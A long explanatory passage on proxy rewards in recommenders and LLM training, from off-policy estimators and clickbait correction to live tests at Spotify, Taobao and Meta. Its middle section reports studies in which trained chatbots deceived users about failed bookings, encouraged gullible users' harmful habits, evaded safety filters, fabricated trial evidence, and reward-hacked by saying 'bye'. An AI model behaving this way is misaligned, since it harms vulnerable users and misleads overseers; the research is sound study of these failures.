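Here $x$ describes the customer, $a$ is the message the old policy sent, $s$ stands for the secondary rewards and $r$ for the purchase. The direction $g(x,a)$ makes message $a$ more likely for such a customer. The weight $w$ corrects for how often the old policy sent each message. For example, if the old policy sent a message to 20% of similar customers and the new policy $\pi$ would send it to 40%, the record counts double. The indicator $o$ is 1 if the log contains the purchase outcome and 0 if not, and $p$ is the chance that $o$ is 1.

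- The first part is a guess. A model predicts purchases from the customer and the message alone.
- The second part uses the click. Another model predicts purchases from the customer, the message and the secondary rewards, and HyPeR adds the difference between the two predictions.
- The third part uses the purchase outcome where the log has it. HyPeR adds the second model's error, and divides by $p$ so that each known outcome also stands in for the missing ones.

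A simplified case with $w=1$, leaving out $g$, shows why a wrong model doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose the first model predicts a 1% chance of a purchase. The customer clicks, so the second model raises this to 5%. The log has the outcome for one customer in five. If the outcome is missing, the estimate is 0.05. If the customer bought something, it is 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 4.80, and if not, 0.05 − 5 × 0.05 = −0.20. Now suppose the model is wrong, and such customers really buy 8% of the time. The average estimate is

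$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times(0.08\times4.80-0.92\times0.20)=0.08.$$

The error has cancelled out, and the first model's errors cancel in the same way because the weights make the logged messages match the new policy's choices on average. This works only if the old policy had some chance of sending every message to every kind of customer and $p$ is correct.

The individual estimates in this example range from −0.20 to 4.80, so they are very noisy. The second model exists to reduce the noise. Takehi and colleagues compare HyPeR with a version that makes the same correction using only the first model. The reduction in variance depends on

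$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\big(\text{error without clicks}^2-\text{error with clicks}^2\big),$$

where the errors are those of the two models' predictions. The first factor is 4 if a fifth of outcomes are known, about 0.1 if nine-tenths are, and zero if none are missing. HyPeR therefore helps most when outcomes are scarce and clicks really improve the prediction. If the second model predicts worse than the first, the noise increases.

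So far HyPeR has used clicks only as evidence about purchases. In the shop, it could learn that a click on message A is worth 0.05 purchases and a click on message C is worth 0.20. Message A would then gain no advantage from its high click rate.

Correcting for the models' errors matters even when a model looks precise. Lee and colleagues tested several estimation methods on about 10,000 records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion site, where the policy's true click rate was 0.420%. A method that relied on its model's predictions gave a 95% interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true value. Methods that reweighted the recorded outcomes gave intervals that contained the true value but were about 20 times as wide.

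### When too much weight on the secondary rewards helps

HyPeR can also reward the secondary signals directly by mixing two gradients, with weight $\gamma$ on the secondary rewards and $1-\gamma$ on the target. In Takehi and colleagues' experiments, the $\gamma$ that gave the best policy for the target alone averaged 0.48 on synthetic data and 0.57 on data from a video platform, although zero might seem the natural choice for an owner who cares only about the target.

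This happens because the target's gradient is noisy when most outcomes are missing. A step in a slightly wrong but stable direction can raise purchases more than a step in a direction that is right only on average. It is the same trade-off between bias and variance as in the formula for mixing clicks and purchases, so the best weight should fall as data accumulate. It did in the video experiment, where the owner valued the secondary rewards at 0.3:

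| Records in the log | Best weight | Weight chosen from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The best weight is unknown in practice, so HyPeR chooses one by training policies with different weights on part of the log and scoring them on the rest. Because these policies have less training data than the final one, the comparison would favor weights that are too high. To correct for this, HyPeR resamples the training part with replacement until it is as large as the full log. The last column shows that this works only roughly, since with 16,000 records the chosen weight was still well above the best one.

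In Takehi and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the log contained a fifth of the outcomes by default. HyPeR with no direct reward for secondary signals always achieved more of the target than the version that ignored those signals. Adding a direct reward helped further when outcomes were especially scarce or the log was small. Methods that trained on secondary rewards alone fell behind as the log grew, because more data couldn't correct their bias. On the video data, HyPeR beat the other methods on the owner's combined goal, and choosing the weight from the log helped most when outcomes were scarce.

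The video data are less realistic than they look because two of the four secondary rewards are calculated from the target. The data come from KuaiRec, a set of records in which 1,411 users watched all of 3,317 short videos. The target is the share of a video's length that a user watched, which can exceed 1 if the user replays it. One of the two rewards shows whether this share was at least 2, and the other whether it was below 0.5. The experiment hides the target in 80% of the records but keeps these two rewards, which give the learner much more information about how much the user watched than a click gives about a purchase.

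The other two secondary rewards are the video's age and its length, neither of which depends on what the user does. So none of the four is a separate reaction to the video, such as a click or a comment, that might be misleading. The experiment shows that HyPeR can use partial information about a hidden target, but is weak evidence about clicks and purchases.

### Purchases that haven't happened yet

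HyPeR also assumes that whether the log contains an outcome depends only on the customer and the situation, not on the message or the outcome itself. Takehi and colleagues' experiments meet this condition because they hide outcomes at random. HyPeR still did better than the alternatives when it had to use noisy data to estimate the chance of seeing an outcome, but that experiment didn't test what happens when the chance depends on the message.

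Purchases can break the assumption if a shop can link a purchase to a message only when the customer clicked, because messages that get more clicks will then also have more recorded outcomes. Satisfaction ratings can break it too, since people who loved or hated something may be more likely to answer.

Delay causes a subtler problem. A customer who will buy next week looks the same today as one who never will. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, describe how this fills the training data with false negatives. Suppose 2% of customers eventually buy, half of them within a week. The shop messaged 1,000 customers long ago, of whom 20 have bought, and another 1,000 a week ago, of whom 10 have bought so far. It could estimate the purchase rate in three ways:

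| Treatment of the recent customers | Estimated purchase rate |
|---|---|
| Count those who haven't bought as non-buyers | 30 / 2,000 = 1.5% |
| Count the buyers, treat the rest as missing | 30 / 1,010 = 3.0% |
| Treat all of them as missing, buyers included | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% |

Only the last fits HyPeR's assumption, and it means ignoring 10 purchases that the shop already knows about. HyPeR can still use the recent customers' clicks. But if the shop introduced a message last week, the log has no complete outcomes for it, so HyPeR cannot correct a wrong prediction about it. This would be the normal situation for headlines, which go stale within days.

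Tejera Vicente and colleagues keep more of the early information by dividing the waiting period into windows. For each window, their model predicts the chance that a customer who hasn't yet bought will do so, and it learns this as soon as the window has closed. If the chances are 1% on the first day, 0.5% in the rest of the week and 0.5% in the rest of the month, the chance of a purchase within the month is

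$$1-0.99\times0.995\times0.995\approx2.0\%.$$

The model also learns from a more frequent signal such as clicks, through shared layers like those at Teads. On records from the advertising company Criteo and a private marketing company, it matched an advanced method for delayed outcomes. It scored 21.5% better on one measure of accuracy than a model that used clicks but ignored delay. The researchers tested how well the model predicted purchases, but not whether a policy based on the predictions would sell more.

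### Correcting for the headline's appeal

Some sites record only clicks. Wang and colleagues try to reduce clickbait in that situation by estimating how much of an item's appeal comes from what users see before they click.

Their model gives each item two scores for each user. One score, $Y$, uses all the item's features. The other uses only the exposure features, such as the title, and the model converts it into a number $h$ between 0 and 1. The model learns both scores from past clicks and predicts clicks from their product, $Y\times h$. When it makes recommendations, it subtracts the score the item would have had if the user knew nothing but the title. For this it replaces $Y$ with the user's average over all items, $c$, so the final score is

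$$Yh-ch=(Y-c)\,h.$$

Suppose $c$ is 1.0, the teaser article has $Y=1.1$ and $h=0.9$, and the plain article has $Y=1.3$ and $h=0.6$. The model predicts more clicks for the teaser (0.99 against 0.78) but recommends the plain article because its final score is higher (0.18 against 0.09). The correction doesn't completely remove the headline's influence, because a more attractive headline still raises the final score of an item that scores above the user's average.

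Wang and colleagues tested this on TikTok videos and on news articles from the Adressa dataset. They counted a TikTok click as satisfying if the user finished the video, gave it a thumbs-up or saved it as a favourite, and 39% of clicks met this definition. They counted a news click as satisfying if the user then spent more than 30 seconds reading, and 69% did. They hid some of each user's satisfying clicks and checked how many of the hidden items appeared in the model's top ten recommendations.

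| Method | TikTok | News |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all clicks | 3.57% | 9.75% |
| Train on all clicks, ignore titles | 3.56% | 9.42% |
| Train only on satisfying clicks | 2.95% | 9.51% |
| Train on all clicks, re-rank by share of satisfying clicks | 3.83% | 10.07% |
| Wang and colleagues' correction | 3.93% | 10.45% |

Training only on satisfying clicks gave the worst result on TikTok. It brought the training signal closer to the goal but discarded 61% of the clicks. On the news data, where it discarded 31%, it hurt performance much less. Re-ranking did better because it kept all the clicks for training and used the scarce evidence of satisfaction only to adjust the order. The correction beat re-ranking, even though re-ranking had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated each item's share of satisfying clicks from the whole dataset, including the clicks they used for testing.

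Wang and colleagues also tested their two-score model without subtracting the headline's appeal. On the top 20 recommendations, this version produced about 60% of the full gain on TikTok and 85% on the news data, so much of the improvement didn't come from the subtraction. Accounting for the headline separately during training seems to have improved the model's scores in general.

The test measures clickbait only indirectly. A disappointing item counts against a method only by taking up space in the top ten, as would an item the user would never have clicked. Users had also clicked all the hidden items, so these tend to have attractive titles, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An excellent article with a dull headline that nobody clicked can't appear among the right answers. However, on the news data, the corrected model recommended fewer articles with a low share of satisfying clicks and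 more with a high share, which is more direct evidence that it reduced clickbait.

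## Simulated audiences: language models trained for approval and sales

Some researchers use simulations to study how training for approval or sales changes a language model. One model writes messages, other models play the customers or users who react, and the researchers train the writer on those reactions. They use simulation because a log of past clicks can't show how a model would change if a company trained it to win those clicks. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update also leaves the effect of such training unclear, because several things changed at once. In a simulation, the researchers know the facts behind each message, so they can measure the proxy and the harm to honesty on the same messages, before and after training, which live systems rarely allow. They can also study harm to vulnerable users without putting anyone at risk.

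### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and news posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three writing jobs: a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source. Training worked like this:

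1. The model writes two versions for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, along with its reasoning.
2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character comments on both versions and picks one.
3. In the first method, rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the version that most characters picked and on the reasoning behind it.
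4. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learns to predict the characters' comments.

The trained and untrained models then wrote about 1,024 new items, and the simulated audience chose between them. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each message for problems. These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model:

| Problem | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: win rate | Llama: messages with the problem |
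|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

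El and Zou call the unsupported figures "disinformation", but their check only detects whether a message contains a number that is missing from the source. It flagged a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a harmless rounding.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above 50% and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, the win rate was 5.9 points above 50% and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, or about three more pitches containing misrepresentation per thousand.

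Most of the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's misleading pitches, for example, rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. Its posts with unsupported figures rose from 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance, but Llama's posts with unsupported figures fell from about 80 to 57, a drop at the edge of statistical significance. Nine of the ten rates rose, so there may be a general tendency, but only the increase in Qwen's unsupported figures is convincing by itself.

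El and Zou also tried an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. With text feedback, the average gain in win rate was larger in all three tasks. Averaged over both methods, populist language rose by 19%, about twice as much as before, and misrepresentation rose by 18%. Unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

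The checks are a weak point. El and Zou compared each one with human judgements of 20 messages. The check for misrepresentation found 8 of 10 real cases, and the check for unsafe encouragement found 6 of 10. Neither raised a false alarm on the 10 clean messages, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate could account for most of the misrepresentation found in Qwen's pitches.

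Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. In a test, 38 people compared 49 pairs of pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They picked the trained version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The paper's significance test treats these choices as independent, but people often agree about which of two pitches is better, so the margin of error is wider than the test implies. The comparison also measures only people's preferences, which are the proxy. It doesn't show that people were rewarding false claims, which were rare in Llama's pitches.

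### A chatbot that found the users it could sway

Five months before the GPT-4o update, an experiment had already tested what might happen if a company trained a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, mainly used Llama-3-8B, a small model with safety training. They wrote four kinds of conversation:

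- A user with a harmful habit, such as gambling, wants support for it.
- A user is thinking about doing something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own views.
- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error.

A second model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both groups.

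Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings. It told people that failed bookings had succeeded. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever.

At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. For the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues then mixed in users who gave better feedback. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

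Behaviour like this is hard to catch by sampling. If a chatbot misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random check of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of missing it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect it, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

The chatbot learned to target gullible users even without being told who they were. In follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. One version gave gameable users red as their favourite colour and the rest blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference even faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it act more cautiously. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so they could be distinguished only by their later replies. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the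 others.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Harmful behaviour barely fell, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. But the chatbot did better on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Filtering the conversations worked better. Another model removed the harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it was given the tool's errors and told that hiding them from the user was deceptive.

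Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Later experiments on other models

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested the effect of size more thoroughly by training 11 models in adapted versions of three of the four settings, with half of the users gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in conversations about harmful habits (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in conversations about trying something harmful for the first time (+0.81) and in political ones (+0.72).

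To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed one of these settings step by step to resemble the first. The direction reversed only after they told the model it was a therapist, described the user as vulnerable and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem better at acting on an explicit warning, but also better at noticing from someone's tone that they want approval. Safety training protected models more than size did, since two 7-billion-parameter models without that training did about as badly as the smallest chat models.

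The training method Eshuijs and colleagues used may also have made harm less likely. Williams and colleagues trained on the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so one unusual reply could have a lot of influence. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful strategy only if it already used that strategy fairly often. Their models were also older than the paper's date suggests, with none newer than Llama 3.

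Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used newer models from the Qwen3 family in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. The trained model plays a prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. It has a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward is almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

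When the juror's belief began at 10%, training increased its average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so honest persuasion could earn a high reward too, and the reward didn't distinguish it from fabrication.

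Telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden helped at first, as did training it on honest examples, but both effects faded as training continued. A penalty in the reward lasted better. If $k$ is the number of kinds of forbidden tactic in a trial, the new reward was roughly

$$\text{rise in the juror's belief}-0.3k.$$

This cut forbidden tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one, but persuasion improved by only about a quarter. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini gave a better trade-off, cutting forbidden tactics by 72% and 61% and improving persuasion by 31% and 49%, respectively.

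The penalty counts each kind of tactic only once per trial, so a prosecutor who loses 0.3 for inventing one piece of evidence can invent five more without losing more. This may be one reason the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same model also played the juror, set the penalty and counted the forbidden tactics, so some of the improvement may come from tactics it failed to detect.

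Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Being able to recognise a false claim doesn't stop a model from making it when doing so earns more reward.

### How well simulated people stand in for real ones

The experiments with gameable users assume that some real people reward harmful answers. Some evidence supports a milder version of this assumption. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted flattering models more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. But people who are already attached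 to a chatbot may both write such messages and talk for longer, so this doesn't show that romantic replies prolong the conversations.

The human study that Williams and colleagues relied on most, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in its training set-up, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they fixed the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll was also a lead researcher on the Williams study, so the result weakened support for his own earlier work. He and his colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

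Simulated audiences may also be too easy to fool. El and Zou's simulated shoppers chose between pitches without seeing the original product description. Wei and colleagues told their simulated juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and included no defence lawyer to object. Real customers can read reviews or return a product. The lack of such checks matters less for clickbait, because a reader has to click before finding out whether the headline was accurate.

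Using several different models as the audience only partly solves the problem. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests AI agents on a panel of nine simulated users, warns that models from different families may share the same biases. Simulated voters are especially doubtful. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of how people interpret political evidence to fit the conclusion they want, and found that language models without an assigned character didn't behave as people did. El and Zou gave their simulated voters characters, which may help, but they tested only the sales pitches on real people.

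Company training is also broader than any of these experiments. El and Zou made one training pass over about a thousand winning messages per task, and their reward didn't penalise false claims. OpenAI combines user ratings with signals for correctness and safety, which might limit the worst behaviour, although they didn't prevent the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Of these experiments, Wei and colleagues' comes closest to such a mixture because it includes a penalty, but their juror was still a model, whereas Meta tested its reward for heart reactions on real users.

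## Live tests of combined rewards

Most large platforms record several signals, which they can combine in three ways. In the table, $S_1, S_2,\dots$ are the signals, such as clicks and purchases in the first week, and $a$ is the action.

| Method | Rule | The shop's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the goal from all the signals | $\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[\hat G(S_1,S_2,\dots)\mid a]$ | Message C |
| Add the signals with weights | $\max_a\ \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}[S_k\mid a]$ | Message A |
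| Maximise one signal and keep the others above a floor | $\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[S_1\mid a]$ with $\mathbb{E}[S_k\mid a]\ge f_k$ | Message B |

The last column applies each rule to the shop with three messages. A forecast $\hat G$ that counts a click on message A as 0.05 purchases and a click on message C as 0.20 favours C. A weighted sum in which one purchase counts for 10 clicks favours A, with 20 points against 18 for B and 17 for C. If the shop maximises clicks but requires at least 0.9 purchases per 100 customers, it must rule out A and choose B, which no weighted sum would pick.

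A company needs past records of the goal to forecast it, but it can set weights and floors without such data, using only its view of what matters. Some systems mix the methods. HyPeR, for example, uses clicks to forecast purchases and can also give clicks their own weight.

### Forecasting two months of podcast listening

Spotify wants to recommend new podcasts that people will keep listening to. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang and colleagues define the goal as the number of days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. If Spotify waited for the full result, the system would learn nothing about a new show for its first two months.

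Their model instead keeps a forecast of each show's average listening on every one of the 60 days. It learns from earlier shows how the days are related, so each new day of data also changes the forecast for the days still to come. A simplified version uses one early signal, the share of new listeners who return the next day. If $E$ is a show's true return rate and $T$ its true 60-day average, the updated forecast is

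$$\hat T=\mu_T+\frac{\text{Cov}(E,T)}{\text{Var}(E)+\sigma^2/n}\,(\bar E-\mu_E).$$

Here $\mu_E$ and $\mu_T$ are the averages over past shows, and the variance and covariance describe how those shows differed. The new show has $n$ listeners so far, of whom a share $\bar E$ returned, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from a single listener.

Suppose past shows averaged 3 days of listening, with a standard deviation of 1 day between shows. On average, 10% of their listeners returned the next day, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.7. A new show has 100 listeners, and 16 return the next day. The fraction in the formula is then 0.028 / (0.0016 + 0.0009) = 11.2, so the forecast rises by 11.2 × 0.06 = 0.67, to 3.67 days.

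The model also estimates the forecast's uncertainty. In this example, the standard deviation falls from 1 day to 0.83. If a million people had tried the show and 16% had returned, the forecast would be 4.05 days, but the standard deviation would still be 0.71, because shows with the same return rate can differ in how long they keep their audience. Only data from later days can reduce it further. This matters for a bandit that uses Thompson sampling, as Spotify's simulated one did. If the bandit treated next-day returns as the goal, its uncertainty would keep shrinking until it settled on one show and stopped trying others.

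The forecast depends on how shows differ, so it resembles the check across arms that Lee and colleagues recommend. It has stronger support than their comparison of five messages at Thumbtack, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 200 shows with at least 2,400 listeners each.

They then simulated four learners on recorded listening data for 200 newer shows:

- One maximised next-day returns, and kept losing ground at a steady rate.
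- One waited for the full 60-day result. It did about as badly until day 60 and then improved.
- One used the forecast, and accumulated much less regret in the first 60 days than the learner that waited.
- One saw every 60-day result immediately, which is impossible in practice. The forecasting learner did only slightly worse.

The forecast's advantage came from the past shows, and without them it did about as well as waiting. In another simulation, the researchers replaced one of 60 available shows every day. There, waiting did no better than maximising next-day returns, and the forecasting learner had less than half the regret of either. Headlines pose the same problem on a shorter timescale.

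Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, comparing rankings with and without the partial results. Zhang and colleagues report a substantial improvement, and Spotify adopted the method. The live system ranked a shelf of shows and did not deliberately explore, so the test supports the forecast but not the bandit built on it. It also provides little evidence about clicks, because the early signals were measurements of the goal itself over its first days.

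### Discounts that lose money at first

An early measurement of the goal can mislead when an action costs money before it pays off. In August 2018 *The Boston Globe* cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The newspaper wanted to maximise revenue over three years. The discount costs $15.52 for each recipient who would have stayed anyway, so it breaks even if about one recipient in 23 stays an extra year. But in the first month, the newspaper would see most of the recipients paying less and few of the cancellations the discount had prevented.

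Yang and colleagues built a surrogate index that forecast long-term revenue from each subscriber's payments and reading in the first six months. They used it to learn which subscribers should get a discount. Once 18 months had passed, they judged several policies by the revenue actually received:

- Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount.
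- Policies trained on the forecast did beat it, unless the forecast used only the first month.
- The policy trained on the six-month forecast earned $8 less per subscriber than one trained on the actual 18-month revenue. The 95% interval ran from $24 less to $5 more.

Forecasts that used only early payments did about as well as those that also used reading data, although the margins of error were wide. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using early payments to predict long-term value. Someone still paying full price in month six will probably keep paying, which a simple total of revenue so far doesn't reflect.

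The forecast could also be wrong about the size of a discount's effect without doing any harm, because choosing whether to offer a discount only requires the right sign of the effect for each kind of subscriber.

These comparisons are less direct than an A/B test between the policies. Yang and colleagues reweighted records from the randomised experiment to estimate what each policy would have earned. They set aside a fifth of the subscribers for this estimate, and probably only about 160 of them had received the discount.

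In July 2019 the newspaper ran a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers, using the learned policy with some added randomness and this time trying six offers. The policy learned from the results would send a quarter of subscribers only a thank-you email, give about half one of the two smallest discounts and leave most of the rest alone. Yang and colleagues estimated the combined benefit of the two learned policies at $4–5 million over three years, but that figure is a projection from the index itself, not money the newspaper had received.

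### Weights that a model learns

DCEO, which Zhang and colleagues built for Taobao's search engine, adds a weighted average of 17 predictions to the ranking formula. The predictions include the chance that the shopper will click and the chance that a shopper who clicks will make a large purchase. A model sets the weights separately for each shopper and search.

If $Y(P)$ is what a shopper would spend over four days when the products she sees have an average score of $P$, the effect that DCEO tries to maximise, for a 5% push to the score, is

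$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1.05P)-Y(P)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(P)\,]}.$$

Suppose shoppers who see many expensive products spend five times as much as others, mainly because they are richer. A score for expensive products would predict spending very well, but showing everyone more of them might raise sales by only 0.1%. A score based on clicks might predict spending less well and still raise sales by 1%. DCEO would favor the click-based score, because a ranking can change which products shoppers see but not how rich they are.

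On recorded data, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a 5% push would raise four-day sales by 2.2% with weights trained for prediction and by 3.1% with weights trained for the effect. Adding another training term, which rewards scores that rank shoppers correctly by spending after adjusting for the data the system has on them, raised the estimate to 5.3%. Used alone, the term gave 4.8%, so most of the improvement did not require optimising the effect directly. Zhang and colleagues regard the term as a rougher but more stable version of the same aim. All these figures are the system's own estimates and could be wrong if its model of why people spend is wrong.

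The weight on click predictions changed with the objective:

| Objective | Weight on click predictions |
|---|---|
| Clicks over four days | 0.999 |
| Number of purchases over four days | 0.531 |
| Sales value over four days | 0.404 |
| Sales value over one day | 0.331 |

Click predictions got the most weight even when the objective was sales. But much of the remaining weight went to predictions of what shoppers buy after clicking, which would count against a product that attracts clicks and then disappoints. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clicks matter more over longer periods because they help people explore. However, the weight on clicks was slightly higher for three-day sales (0.417) than for four-day sales, so the pattern is not completely regular.

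A 41-day live test compared DCEO's score with an ordinary prediction of sales value, which had the same strength in the control group's ranking. DCEO increased sales by 0.36%, clicks by 0.36% and the number of purchases by 0.12%, so about two-thirds of the gain in sales came from larger purchases. Zhang and colleagues don't give margins of error, so it's hard to rule out chance for such a small gain. They acknowledge that the test doesn't verify the estimated effect of a 5% push, and suggest checking it by randomly varying the strength of the new term.

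At ShareChat, an Indian social media company, Jeunen and colleagues randomised the weights on nine predicted signals, such as likes and shares, for 4.5 million users over three weeks. They hoped to find the weights that would retain the most users, but the estimates were too noisy to be useful, with margins that allowed for an increase of up to 300%. They therefore chose the weights using a "learnt reward", itself a combined proxy, which they had fitted to past A/B tests so that it would detect real improvements more reliably.

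They tested the resulting weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms:

| Change, 95% interval | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

On platform A, the learnt reward rose while retention barely moved. On platform B, both rose, perhaps because Jeunen and colleagues learnt separate weights for each of its feeds, or because the platforms differ in other ways. Large gains were unlikely on either platform because the existing weights had already been chosen as those that best tracked retention, then adjusted through several rounds of A/B tests.

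### Weights that people set

Google researchers wanted infrequent users of a large recommendation platform to visit more often. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed 2 million such users for five months, and only 2.3% became frequent visitors. Because this change took months and was hard to trace to any single recommendation, the researchers looked for early habits that predicted it. Two of the best predictors were the variety of topics a user watched or read about and how soon the user returned to the home page.

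They added each habit to the reward by multiplication. For variety, the new reward was

$$R=R_0\,e^{5(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})},$$

where $R_0$ is the old reward and $D$ measures how widely and evenly a user's history is spread over topics, with and without the new item. An item that raises $D$ by 0.1 has its reward multiplied by 1.65, and one that lowers it by 0.1 has its reward multiplied by 0.61. In the home-page version, the reward was 11 times as large if the user returned within a set time and found something else worth finishing or spending time on.

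Because the variety bonus multiplies the reward, an item that nobody opens has a reward of zero and gets no credit for variety. The bonus resembles potential-based bonuses, which are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only when they are added to the reward. That guarantee doesn't apply here, and the researchers wanted the best policy to change.

In live tests by Wang and colleagues, both rewards improved measures of how often people visited. The effect of the variety reward grew during the test, and the home-page reward mainly helped infrequent users, as intended. The researchers had chosen to reward these two habits because they predicted frequent visits, but did not estimate the effect of encouraging them until the live tests. The tests are more convincing for the home-page reward, since returning to the home page is already a small part of visiting more often. For variety, the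 researchers measured a stand-in for long-term visits instead of waiting five months.

Meta's test of heart reactions had a less encouraging result. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the company's chatbot. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score. They differed only in the weight given to a model that predicted whether a user would mark an answer with a heart. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand.

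| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Rate of unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts, and the most heavily trained one received about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it assumes that prompts are independent, although one person can send many.

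The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a good day and repeatedly said "bye". People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot had learned to imitate the endings of pleasant conversations. This is reward hacking, raising the measured reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the goal behind it.

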